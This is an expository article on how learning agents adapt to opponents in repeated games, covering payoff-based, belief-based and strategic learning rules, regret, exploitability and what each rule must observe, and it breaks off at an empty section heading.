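# How learning agents adapt to opponents in repeated games, and how to monitor them

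## Repeated games and the agents that learn in them

In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, many times with the same rules and payoffs. Economists and computer scientists use repeated games to model sellers who reset their prices every day, advertisers who bid in one auction after another, and any two people or programs that interact repeatedly. The theory of learning in games is about what happens when players start out not knowing how to play the stage game well and adjust their behaviour from round to round.

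### The stage game

Matching pennies is a small stage game in which everything turns on predicting the other player. Two players, Even and Odd, each hide a coin showing heads or tails and then reveal it at the same moment. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd. If they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. A payoff matrix lists the result for every pair of actions, with Even's payoff first:

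| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. A player's best reply is the action that earns them the most against a given choice by the other player. Even's best reply is to match Odd's choice, and Odd's is to choose the opposite of Even's, so in every cell one player would have earned more by switching.

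Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a rule such as "heads with probability 0.7". Suppose Odd shows heads with probability *q*. Even then earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average from heads, and 1 − 2*q* from tails. Even should always play heads if *q* is above one half and always play tails if it is below. Even has no reason to prefer either side only when *q* is exactly one half. By the same calculation, Odd is indifferent only when Even shows heads with probability one half. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players toss a fair coin and each earns zero on average.

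If Even's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 7 and Odd's payoffs stay the same, Even still plays heads half the time in equilibrium, but Odd now plays heads only one time in five (7*q* − (1 − *q*) equals 1 − 2*q* when *q* is 0.2). A player's equilibrium mix in such a game depends on the *other* player's payoffs. Someone who knows only their own payoffs therefore cannot calculate their half of the equilibrium, and has to find it through play, if at all.

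### What repetition adds

*Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) defines a repeated game as one with a fixed number of rounds, where each round's payoff depends only on that round's actions and a player's overall payoff is the sum across rounds. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the players remember. After ten rounds of matching pennies, for example, the players have seen ten pairs of coins, and if Odd's coins show a pattern, Even can profit from it. A strategy for the repeated game is therefore a rule for choosing the next action, possibly at random, based on what the player has observed so far.

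Later rounds also give a player a reason to accept less today. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players earn 0.5 if both choose A and 0.2 if both choose B. If one chooses B and the other A, the one who chose B earns 0.8 and the other earns 0. In a single round, B is the best reply to either choice. In a repeated game where both have been choosing A, a player who switches to B gains 0.3 once, but loses 0.3 in every later round if the other player then chooses B in all of them. This threat is weaker when both players know which round is the last, because neither can be punished after it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review article, describes a market version in which two sellers may both keep their prices high over repeated rounds, even where a low price is the best reply to any price in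 a single round.

### What a learner can observe

How a player can learn depends on what it sees after each round. With the least information, it sees only its own payoff. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, describes such a player as facing a black box. The player chooses an action and receives a payoff, and it doesn't need to know how many others are playing or what its untried actions would earn. Computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines.

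A player with more information knows its own payoff matrix and sees what the opponent did, so it can work out its forgone payoffs, which are what the actions it did not choose would have earned that round. Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if it uses this information and ignores the other players' payoffs, and completely (or radically) uncoupled if it uses only the player's own actions and payoffs.

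A player who also knows the opponent's payoffs can use them to predict what the opponent is likely to do next. But Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) remark in a footnote to *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that what others do is much easier to observe than why they do it. Zero-sum games are an exception. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, points out that a player who knows that the game is zero-sum and knows her own payoffs automatically knows the opponent's. In matching pennies, a player who knows the rules can also work out the other player's coin from the result. This makes the game a convenient example, but also an unusually easy one for a player.

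Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic adjustment process is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium if it is uncoupled, meaning that each player adjusts without using the other players' payoffs. This holds even across a family of games that each have exactly one equilibrium. They assumed nothing about whether the players respond sensibly, so the obstacle is purely the missing information. Random search can partly overcome it.

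### Three kinds of learner

Learners differ in the information they use to choose actions. A payoff-based learner uses only the payoffs from its own past actions. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives an example that uses the random search just mentioned. A player has a shelf of hats, each holding tickets with actions written on them, so that each hat represents one mixed strategy. In each round the player draws a ticket from the current hat and plays the action written on it. Occasionally the telephone rings, and the distracted player picks an action at random instead. After a "day" of many rounds, the player compares the average payoff from the ordinary rounds with the average payoff each action earned during phone calls. If any action did better than the ordinary rounds by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random, with every hat having some chance of being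 picked. Otherwise the player keeps the current hat.

This procedure does not refer to an opponent. Yet when both players in a finite two-player game follow it with suitable settings, their behaviour late in the game is close to equilibrium with high probability. The players find an equilibrium by chance and stay near it through inertia, but they do not know when they have found one and may later move away from it.

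A belief-based learner predicts what the opponent will do from the opponent's past actions and responds to that prediction. In fictitious play, the standard example, the learner counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and plays the best reply. If Odd has shown heads in six rounds out of ten, Even plays heads. An older rule, which goes back to the economist Cournot, assumes that the opponent will repeat its action from the latest round. Novikov and colleagues note that fictitious play assumes the opponent's behaviour does not change, which is false whenever the opponent is learning too.

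A strategic learner takes into account that the opponent is learning, and that its own actions affect what the opponent learns. The simplest kind only uses this to predict the opponent better. If Odd knows that Even follows Cournot's rule, Odd knows that Even's next coin will match Odd's last one, and can win every round after the first by alternating heads and tails. A more far-sighted learner also teaches, accepting a lower payoff now to move the opponent towards behaviour that gives the learner a higher payoff later. Hartline describes markets in which one seller commits to a high price, rivals play their best reply by charging a medium-high price, and all the sellers end up better off than if everyone had charged low prices. The seller who committed to the high price may lose sales until the rivals adjust.

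The distinction between payoff-based and belief-based learners is not always sharp. One rule keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and picks the action with the highest total. It makes no explicit forecast, but each total equals the action's expected payoff against the opponent's observed frequencies of play, multiplied by the number of rounds. The rule therefore makes the same choices as fictitious play, and Hartline calls it the one-player version of fictitious play. For most purposes it belongs with the belief-based learners, because it needs forgone payoffs, and a strictly payoff-based learner has only the payoffs it received.

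### Lag, exploitability and regret

Adaptation lag is the number of rounds between a change in the opponent's behaviour and the learner's switch to the new best reply. Suppose Odd shows heads for 100 rounds and tails from then on. Under Cournot's rule, Even switches after one round. Under fictitious play, Even keeps playing heads until the tails outnumber the heads, which takes about another 100 rounds. If Odd had started with 1,000 heads, it would have taken about 1,000 rounds.

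A learner with a short lag also reacts to chance events. Hartline explains this trade-off with a family of rules that shift probability towards actions that have done well, at a speed set by a learning rate. A higher rate makes the learner adjust faster but also makes it more sensitive to noise. A quick learner can also be easy to exploit, as the alternating Odd player showed.

Exploitability measures that second danger as how much more than a stated benchmark an opponent who knows the learning rule can earn. In matching pennies, the natural benchmark is the equilibrium payoff, which is zero. In games that are not zero-sum, the usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other player then responds optimally. If a learner in matching pennies does not randomise, an Odd player who knows its rule can run the rule in advance, see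 which side of the coin the learner will show, and show the opposite. Odd then earns a penny every round, so the learner's exploitability is one penny per round, the maximum possible. A player who tosses a fair coin each round has an exploitability of zero but never adapts. If Odd shows heads nine times in ten, the coin-tosser still earns nothing on average, while an Even player who always showed heads would earn an average of 0.8 pennies a round.

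Regret puts a number on that kind of missed opportunity. It is the average payoff lost compared with the best single action in hindsight. If the learner played $a_t$ in round $t$, the opponent played $b_t$, and $u$ is the learner's payoff, then regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \frac{1}{T}\left[\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)\right].$$

Take five rounds of matching pennies in which Even follows Cournot's rule, starting with heads, and Odd shows a single stray tails:

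| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd's coin | H | T | H | H | H | |
| Even's coin | H | H | T | H | H | |
| Even's payoff | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Payoff from always heads | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Payoff from always tails | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The best single action was heads, which would have earned 3 in total. Even earned 1, so regret is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4 pennies per round. Even lost two rounds because of the stray tails, one when it appeared and one when Even reacted to it.

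A learning rule has vanishing regret if this average tends to zero over time, whatever the opponent does. No deterministic rule has vanishing regret. Hartline proves this with an environment that gives a payoff of 0 for the action the rule is about to choose and 1 for every other action. The learner earns 0 in every round, while some fixed action would have earned an average of at least one half per round. Swap regret, a stricter measure, takes each action the learner used and compares it with the other actions over the rounds in which the learner used it.

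Low regret is a limited guide to behaviour from round to round. In Talebi's simulation of matching pennies, both players use regret matching, a rule that makes a switch more likely the more the player regrets not having switched before. The frequencies of their actions over the whole run settle towards equilibrium, but averages over a window of 200 rounds keep fluctuating. Someone who recorded only one such window could easily mistake the players for biased ones.

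The formula also assumes that the opponent would have played the same actions whatever the player did, which is often false when the opponent is also learning. Two players who both choose A for five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above earn 2.5 each. Either player would have earned 4 by always playing B against the same actions, so each has a regret of 0.3 per round. But actually switching to B might have ended the cooperation at once.

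### Why the kind of learner matters to an observer

Programs already play repeated games for money. Hartline notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use algorithms, and that many marketplaces offer algorithms to their participants as a product. Some families of learning rules lead to equilibrium of the stage game, which in a market means competitive prices, while others tend towards higher prices. A regulator may therefore want to know which family a seller uses. The learning rule also affects how an AI agent responds when conditions change and how easily others can steer it.

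Shah and Marden give a recent example of steering. They start from a payoff-based algorithm that gives each player a mood. A content player nearly always repeats its last satisfactory action, a discontented player tries actions at random, and high payoffs make contentment more likely. If every player uses the algorithm, play in a broad class of games concentrates in the long run on the actions with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, those actions are A for both players.

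If one player is replaced by one that always plays A, the remaining learner drifts to B and earns 0.8, while its partner earns nothing. If the replacement acts at random instead, the learner never settles. A self-interested player can do better by using the same algorithm with one parameter changed. If that parameter is twice the other players' value, the long-run outcome maximises the sum of all players' payoffs with that player's payoff counted double.

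Every other payoff-based algorithm also has this problem in at least one game of this class. Shah and Marden construct two three-player games in which, once one player is stubborn, a learner receives the same payoffs for the same actions in both games, although the group's best outcome requires A in one and B in the other. The games differ only in another player's payoff, which the learner cannot see. These results show that one other player can lead a payoff-based agent to an outcome its designer never intended, even when the agent follows its rule perfectly. They concern the long-run behaviour of algorithms meant to maximise a group's total payoff, so they do not show that every payoff-based agent is easy to exploit.

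It is hard to tell which kind of agent one is dealing with. Hartline points out that a seller who commits to a high price to pull rivals' prices up looks the same as one who posts a high price without knowing whether it is a good one.

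## Three families of learning rule

Most learning rules have two parts. The first updates a score for each action, called its attraction, after every round. The second turns the attractions into probabilities of choosing each action. The three families differ mainly in how they update the attractions.

Let $A_t(a)$ be the attraction of action $a$ after round $t$. As in the formula for regret, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions that the learner and the opponent took in round $t$, and $u(a,b)$ is the learner's payoff from playing $a$ against $b$. Many rules then choose the next action by the logit formula

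$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda A_t(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda A_t(a')}}.$$

Here $p_{t+1}(a)$ is the probability that the learner plays $a$ in the next round, and the sum runs over all the learner's actions. The sensitivity $\lambda$ sets how strongly choices respond to differences in attraction. At $\lambda = 0$ the learner picks uniformly at random, and when $\lambda$ is large it picks the action with the highest attraction almost every time. If heads has an attraction 0.4 higher than tails, a learner with $\lambda = 1$ plays heads 60% of the time and a learner with $\lambda = 5$ plays it 88% of the time.

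Notation varies between papers. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) calls this sensitivity the intensity of choice and writes it as $\beta$, while other papers use $\lambda$ for something else.

### Payoff-based rules: Roth–Erev and Q-learning

In the 1990s the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev modelled learning in games on an old finding from animal psychology, that animals repeat actions that brought them a reward. In its basic form, their rule adds each payoff to the attraction of the action that earned it:

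$$A_t(a) = \phi A_{t-1}(a) + \mathbb{1}[a = a_t]\,u(a_t, b_t).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a = a_t]$ equals 1 if $a$ is the action the learner chose and 0 otherwise. The retention rate $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old attraction that remains after each round, so at $\phi = 1$ the learner forgets nothing. In this version, Roth and Erev made the probability of each action equal to its share of the total attraction instead of using the logit formula. This only works if no attraction is negative, so the modeller first shifts all payoffs until the lowest is zero.

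In matching pennies, a win then counts 2 and a loss counts 0. Suppose Even starts with an attraction of 1 for each side and forgets nothing. If Even wins with heads, the attraction of heads rises to 3 and Even plays it three times in four. If Even loses with heads, neither attraction changes, and Even still plays each side half the time. Learning also slows as the attractions grow. If both attractions had been 50, the same win would have raised the probability of heads only from 50% to 51%. Roth and Erev also proposed a version in which a small part of each payoff goes to the other actions, so that the learner keeps experimenting.

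Q-learning, which comes from computer science, estimates an average payoff where Roth and Erev's rule accumulates a total. For a player who treats every round alike, the update is

$$A_t(a_t) = A_{t-1}(a_t) + \eta\,[\,u(a_t, b_t) - A_{t-1}(a_t)\,],$$

and the attractions of all other actions stay as they were. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the payoff that arrived and the payoff the learner expected. The learning rate $\eta$ is the fraction of that error by which the learner corrects its estimate. Hampton (2007), in *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain*, gives the same formula as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of how animals come to associate events with rewards. A learner of this kind lowers the attraction of heads after a loss, and it reacts as strongly in round 1,000 as in round 10 if $\eta$ stays fixed.

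The full version of Q-learning keeps separate attractions for different situations, which computer scientists call states. If $x_t$ is the state in round $t$, the update becomes

$$A_t(x_t, a_t) = A_{t-1}(x_t, a_t) + \eta\,\big[\,u(a_t, b_t) + \gamma \max_{a'} A_{t-1}(x_{t+1}, a') - A_{t-1}(x_t, a_t)\,\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, weights future payoffs. It multiplies the best payoff the learner currently expects from the next state onwards. In a pricing game, the state might be the prices both sellers charged last time. The learner can then find out that cutting its price leads to a state with poor profits. It still learns only from the payoffs its own actions earned, and it has no model of why the rival responds as it does.

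### Belief-based rules: the versions of fictitious play

A belief-based learner gives an attraction to every action, including ones it has never tried. Let $q_t(b)$ be its estimate, after round $t$, of the probability that the opponent will play $b$. The attraction of each action is its expected payoff under that belief:

$$A_t(a) = \sum_b q_t(b)\,u(a,b).$$

In ordinary fictitious play, $q_t(b)$ is the share of past rounds in which the opponent played $b$, and the learner always picks the action with the highest attraction. The recency-weighted form gives older rounds less weight:

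$$q_t(b) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t} \phi^{\,t-s}\,\mathbb{1}[b_s = b]}{\sum_{s=1}^{t} \phi^{\,t-s}}.$$

The retention rate $\phi$ now applies to observations of the opponent. At $\phi = 0.9$, a coin from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. The formula is ordinary fictitious play at $\phi = 1$ and becomes Cournot's rule as $\phi$ falls to 0.

When $\phi$ is below 1 and the players have played many rounds, the belief changes by a fixed fraction of each error:

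$$q_t(b) = q_{t-1}(b) + \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[b_t = b] - q_{t-1}(b)), \qquad \eta = 1 - \phi.$$

This update has the same form as the Q-learning update, but it corrects the learner's forecast of the opponent's action instead of its forecast of a payoff. One observation of the opponent therefore changes the attractions of all the learner's actions.

Smoothed fictitious play keeps these beliefs but replaces the strict best reply with the logit formula. If Odd has shown heads in six rounds out of ten, Even expects a payoff of 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails. An ordinary fictitious player would then always show heads, whereas a smoothed one with $\lambda = 5$ shows heads 88% of the time, so an opponent who knows the rule can no longer predict every coin. Smoothing also removes the jump at indifference, where one more observation can reverse an ordinary fictitious player's choice.

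### Exponential weights

Computer scientists know a nearly identical rule as exponential weights, multiplicative weights or Hedge. In the version with full feedback, the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned. It starts with a weight of 1 on each action, multiplies each weight by $e^{\lambda u(a, b_t)}$ after round $t$, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight.

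After $t$ rounds, the weight on action $a$ is $e$ raised to the power of $\lambda$ times the total payoff $a$ would have earned. As already noted, such a total is just the expected payoff under fictitious play multiplied by the number of rounds:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} u(a, b_s) = t \sum_b q_t(b)\,u(a,b),$$

where $q_t(b)$ is the belief from ordinary fictitious play. Substituting this into the weights gives

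$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda t \sum_b q_t(b) u(a,b)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda t \sum_b q_t(b) u(a',b)}}.$$

Exponential weights is smoothed fictitious play with a sensitivity of $\lambda t$. If Odd has shown six heads in ten rounds, exponential weights with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives heads a probability of 88%, as does smoothed fictitious play with $\lambda = 5$.

The sensitivity rises with every round if $\lambda$ stays fixed. If Odd had shown 60 heads in 100 rounds, the same learner would play tails with a probability of about two in a billion. The designer has to lower $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/t$ to match smoothed fictitious play with a constant sensitivity. Galla and Farmer note that the rule with undiscounted payoffs also corresponds to the replicator dynamics of population biology, which describes how successful types spread.

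The equivalence depends on full feedback. If the learner sees only its own payoff, a common variant of exponential weights divides that payoff by the probability of the action played, adds the result to that action's running total, and leaves the other totals unchanged. When the learner plays an action that had a 10% probability, it adds ten times the payoff, which on average makes up for the rounds when it plays something else. This variant is a payoff-based rule.

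### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, combined reinforcement and belief learning in a single formula. Experience-weighted attraction, or EWA, updates two quantities after each round:

$$N_t = \phi(1-\kappa)N_{t-1} + 1,$$

$$A_t(a) = \frac{\phi N_{t-1}A_{t-1}(a) + \big[\delta + (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a_t]\big]\,u(a, b_t)}{N_t}.$$

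The experience weight $N_t$ is a discounted count of past rounds. When $N_{t-1}$ is high, because the learner has a lot of experience or strong initial views, one more round changes its attractions less. The term in square brackets equals 1 for the action the learner chose and $\delta$ for every other action, so the learner gives full weight to the payoff it received and counts only a fraction $\delta$ of each forgone payoff.

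The parameter $\kappa$ controls whether attractions behave like averages or totals. At $\kappa = 0$, they are weighted averages of payoffs. At $\kappa = 1$, $N_t$ stays at 1 and the payoffs add up, which can lock the learner into an action that did well early on. The 1999 paper uses a separate discount rate $\rho$ in place of $\phi(1-\kappa)$. The version with $\kappa$ comes from Camerer, Ho and Chong in *Behavioural Game Theory*. They interpret $\phi$ as either forgetting or deliberately discarding old information because the environment is changing. They suggest that $\delta$ depends on how readily players imagine what they could have earned and how reliable their information about it is.

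At $\delta = 0$, forgone payoffs have no effect. If $\kappa = 1$ as well, the EWA update reduces to

$$A_t(a) = \phi A_{t-1}(a) + \mathbb{1}[a=a_t]\,u(a_t,b_t),$$

which is Roth and Erev's update, with the logit formula in place of their proportional one. If instead $\kappa = 0$ and the players have played many rounds, the attraction of the chosen action changes exactly as in Q-learning with $\eta = 1 - \phi$. The attractions of the other actions shrink towards zero under EWA, while Q-learning leaves them alone. EWA therefore comes close to Q-learning without containing it.

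At $\delta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0$, EWA is belief learning, although it never calculates a belief. To see why, suppose that $A_{t-1}(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ under some belief $q_{t-1}$. Putting this into the EWA formula gives

$$A_t(a) = \sum_b \left[\frac{\phi N_{t-1}\,q_{t-1}(b) + \mathbb{1}[b = b_t]}{N_t}\right] u(a,b).$$

The term in square brackets is the recency-weighted belief after one more observation, so the new attraction is again an expected payoff under the learner's current belief. The same holds in every later round. The starting belief has an initial weight of $N_0$ rounds of evidence. The rule is smoothed fictitious play when $\phi = 1$ and a smoothed version of Cournot's rule when $\phi = 0$. Setting $\delta$, $\kappa$, $\phi$ and $N_0$ all to 1 gives exponential weights.

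A learner with $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives some weight to forgone payoffs, but less than to the payoffs it received. Camerer and Ho's estimates for people were generally around 0.5. Moving $\delta$ from 0 to 1 turns a reinforcement learner into a belief learner only if $\kappa$ is 0, because attractions that add up grow over time while expected payoffs do not.

Camerer and colleagues later replaced most of the fixed parameters with functions of what the player has seen. Their self-tuning EWA calculates a surprise index

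$$S_t = \sum_b \big(h_t(b) - r_t(b)\big)^2,$$

where $h_t(b)$ is the share of all rounds in which the opponent played $b$, and $r_t(b)$ is 1 for the opponent's latest action and 0 for the rest. The retention rate is then $\phi_t = 1 - S_t/2$. If a rival charges one price for nine rounds and a new price in the tenth, the index is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$ and $\phi_t$ falls to 0.19, so the learner discards most of what it knew. If the rival had kept to its old price, $\phi_t$ would have been 1.

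In games where players have to randomise, this definition would count ordinary variation in play as surprise (about every second move in matching pennies). Camerer and colleagues therefore calculate $r_t$ over the last $W$ rounds, where $W$ is the number of actions in use at equilibrium, which is two in matching pennies. They also set $\delta_t = \phi_t / W$, so a self-tuning learner in matching pennies gives forgone payoffs a weight of at most one half.

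### The influence model

The rules so far respond to what has already happened. But if Even has just shown heads, Odd has seen it too and may respond. *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* (Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty, 2008) modelled players who allow for this response. Its participants played the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the version used in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026), the employee earns points by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer does not, so the employee, like Even, wants to match.

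For Even in matching pennies, let $q_t$ be the estimated probability that Odd will show heads. The influence model updates it by

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[b_t = \text{heads}] - q_{t-1}) - \mu\,(\mathbb{1}[a_t = \text{heads}] - z_{t-1}).$$

The term with $\eta$ is recency-weighted fictitious play. In the last term, $z_{t-1}$ is Even's estimate of the probability Odd gave to Even showing heads, and $\mu$ is the weight on Odd's expected reaction. If Even shows heads, Odd will expect heads more strongly and, wanting a mismatch, will lean towards tails. Even therefore lowers its estimate of the probability that Odd will show heads. If the learner is Odd, the last term has a plus sign, because the opponent wants to match. Hsieh and colleagues, who write $\mu$ as $\kappa$, point out that the model reduces to fictitious play when this weight is zero.

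Even cannot see $z_{t-1}$, but can work backwards from Odd's payoffs. If Odd chooses by the logit formula with sensitivity $\lambda$, a probability $q$ of heads implies that Odd's own belief was

$$z = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4\lambda}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If Odd seems likely to show heads, for instance, Odd must be expecting tails from Even, so $z$ is below one half.

Suppose that in one round Even shows heads, Odd shows tails, and Even loses a penny. Before the round, all attractions are zero and Even's estimates $q$ and $z$ are one half. Let $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0.1$. Hsieh and colleagues used the same $\eta$ and $\mu$ for their computerised employer, taking them from the average play of people in an earlier experiment. EWA has $\kappa = 0$, $\phi = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.5$ and a settled experience weight, so that it learns at the same speed as the other rules.

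| Rule | New attraction of heads | New attraction of tails | Probability of heads next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.30 | 0 | 43% |
| EWA with δ = 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.15 | 39% |
| Smoothed, recency-weighted fictitious play | −0.30 | +0.30 | 35% |
| Influence model | −0.40 | +0.40 | 31% |

The Q-learner lowers its value for heads and leaves its value for tails unchanged. The fictitious player lowers its estimate of the probability that Odd plays heads from 0.5 to 0.35, which also credits tails with the penny it would have won. EWA gives tails half that credit. The influence learner lowers its estimate by the same amount as the fictitious player and then by another 0.05, because Odd has just seen the learner play heads and is now more likely to play tails again.

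If Odd had shown heads and Even had won, the Q-learner would play heads 57% of the time in the next round and the fictitious player 65%. The influence learner would play heads only 60% of the time, because it predicts that Odd will move away from heads after losing with it. Adjusting for Odd's reaction strengthens the response to a loss and weakens the response to a win.

Roth and Erev's original rule is missing from the table because it needs the shifted payoffs. With those, the loss counts as zero and Even stays at 50%. Camerer and colleagues use the same shift in EWA to avoid negative payoffs, and it would put their learner with $\delta = 0.5$ at 43% instead of 39%. Adding a constant to every payoff can change a reinforcement learner's choices but not a belief-based learner's.

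Hsieh and colleagues describe influence play as making choices that influence what the other person will do, but the update formula only corrects a forecast for the next round and includes no plan for later rounds.

### Levels of reasoning

An influence learner assumes that the opponent adapts to the learner's past actions. The opponent might also make that assumption about the learner, and theorists describe this regress with levels. A level-0 player follows some adaptive rule, such as fictitious play or EWA. A level-$k$ player assumes that the opponent is at level $k-1$, predicts its next action, and responds to the prediction:

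$$A^{(k)}_t(a) = \sum_b \hat p^{\,(k-1)}_{t+1}(b)\,u(a,b).$$

Here $\hat p^{\,(k-1)}_{t+1}(b)$ is the probability that a level-$(k-1)$ opponent would play $b$ next. To calculate it, the learner puts itself in the opponent's position and uses the opponent's payoffs. Suppose that Even and Odd have each shown heads in six of the last ten rounds and that level 0 is ordinary fictitious play. Each level then chooses as follows:

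| Level | Even shows | Odd shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | tails |
| 1 | tails | tails |
| 2 | tails | heads |
| 3 | heads | heads |

A level-1 Even beats a level-0 Odd, but a level-3 Even loses to the same opponent, so reasoning further helps only if the player guesses the opponent's level correctly.

Papers number the levels differently. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018) simulates "level-2" learners, who assume that the opponent uses EWA, predict its move and pre-empt it. These are level-1 players in the numbering above.

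A learner can also infer the opponent's level. It starts with a probability for each level and, after every round, multiplies it by the probability that a player at that level would have taken the observed action. If a level-0 player would have taken that action with probability 0.8 and a level-1 player with probability 0.4, the odds of level 0 against level 1 double. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, used similar Bayesian principles to build artificial opponents that differed in how deeply they could nest beliefs of the form "I think that you think that I think".

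In the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues, a player who reasons $K$ steps believes the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, from 0 to $K-1$. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution, $f(K) = e^{-\tau}\tau^K/K!$, where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. With $\tau = 1.5$, about 22% of players pick at random, 33% reason one step and 25% reason two. A two-step player considers only the first two groups and so believes 40% of the others pick at random. The model describes games that people play once. Camerer and colleagues use it to set the starting attractions for EWA, which then models the learning.

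### Sophisticated learners and teachers

In Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2002, a population contains two kinds of player. Adaptive players use EWA. Sophisticated players know that others use it, and respond to a forecast of what everyone will do. A sophisticated player's attractions are

$$A^{S}_t(a) = \sum_b \big[\sigma'\,p^{S}_{t+1}(b) + (1-\sigma')\,p^{E}_{t+1}(b)\big]\,u(a,b).$$

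In this formula, $p^{E}_{t+1}(b)$ is the probability that an EWA learner in the opponent's position would play $b$, and $p^{S}_{t+1}(b)$ is the probability that a sophisticated opponent would. $\sigma'$ is the share of players that the sophisticated player believes are sophisticated, which may differ from the true share $\sigma$. If $\sigma' = 0$, the player assumes that everyone else is adaptive and reasons one level above them. If $\sigma'$ is positive, each sophisticated player's choice depends on what the others will choose, so the modeller has to solve all their equations together. When all players are sophisticated and know it, the model no longer involves learning and reduces to quantal response equilibrium, a variant of Nash equilibrium in which players make mistakes, but are less likely to make those that lose them more payoff.

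A number-guessing game shows the difference between adaptive and sophisticated players. Many people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the last average was 30, an adaptive player who expects it to stay there names 20. A sophisticated player expects the others to name 20, so she names 13.

So far the sophisticated player looks only one round ahead. A far-sighted player compares whole plans of action and chooses the one with the highest discounted payoff:

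$$\max_{a_{t+1},\dots,a_T}\; \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t-1} \sum_b \hat p_s(b)\,u(a_s, b).$$

The game ends in round $T$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning. $\hat p_s(b)$ is the forecast probability that the opponent will play $b$ in round $s$ after seeing the plan's earlier actions. Because each action changes the forecasts for later rounds, the best plan can include the kind of short-term sacrifice described earlier, which is called strategic teaching.

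Camerer and colleagues apply the model to a lending game in which one borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender sees how the borrower treated the earlier ones. In each round, the borrower earns 60 by repaying a loan, 150 by defaulting and 10 if the lender refuses. If lenders stop lending after a default, a borrower who defaults at once earns 150 + 7 × 10 = 220. One who repays seven times and defaults on the last loan earns 7 × 60 + 150 = 570, provided that the lenders keep lending until then. The teaching costs the borrower 90 in each round of repayment, because defaulting would have earned 150 instead of 60.

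The lenders in this model learn from experience whether lending pays, without considering whether the borrower is honest or what it plans to do. The borrower therefore only needs to teach them that lending pays. Opponent shaping, a family of machine-learning methods, similarly trains an agent to account for how its actions change its opponent's learning updates.

### What each rule needs to observe

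Only the strategic rules use the opponent's payoffs. The others are uncoupled, so Hart and Mas-Colell's result limits what their smooth, deterministic versions can achieve. Among the uncoupled rules, a learner using fictitious play must see the opponent's actions, while one using exponential weights or EWA needs only the forgone payoffs. A bidder could use exponential weights without seeing any rival bids if the auction site reported what each of the bidder's alternative bids would have earned. Camerer and colleagues suggest averaging the possible values when forgone payoffs are uncertain.

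| Rule | Payoff received | Forgone payoffs | Opponent's actions | Opponent's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth–Erev | Yes | No | No | No |
| Q-learning | Yes | No | Only if they form part of the state | No |
| Fictitious play (all versions) | Follows from own payoff matrix | Follow from own payoff matrix | Yes | No |
| Exponential weights, full feedback | Yes | Yes | Only to work out forgone payoffs | No |
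| EWA with δ above 0 | Yes | Yes | Only to work out forgone payoffs | No |
| Influence model | Follows from own payoff matrix | Follow from own payoff matrix | Yes | Yes, to predict the reaction |
| Level-*k* learner, *k* of 1 or more | Follows from own payoff matrix | Follow from own payoff matrix | Yes | Yes, with an assumed learning rule |
| Sophisticated EWA, including teachers | Follows from own payoff matrix | Follow from own payoff matrix | Yes | Yes, with the opponent's EWA parameters |

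## Theory: how fast each kind of learner adapts

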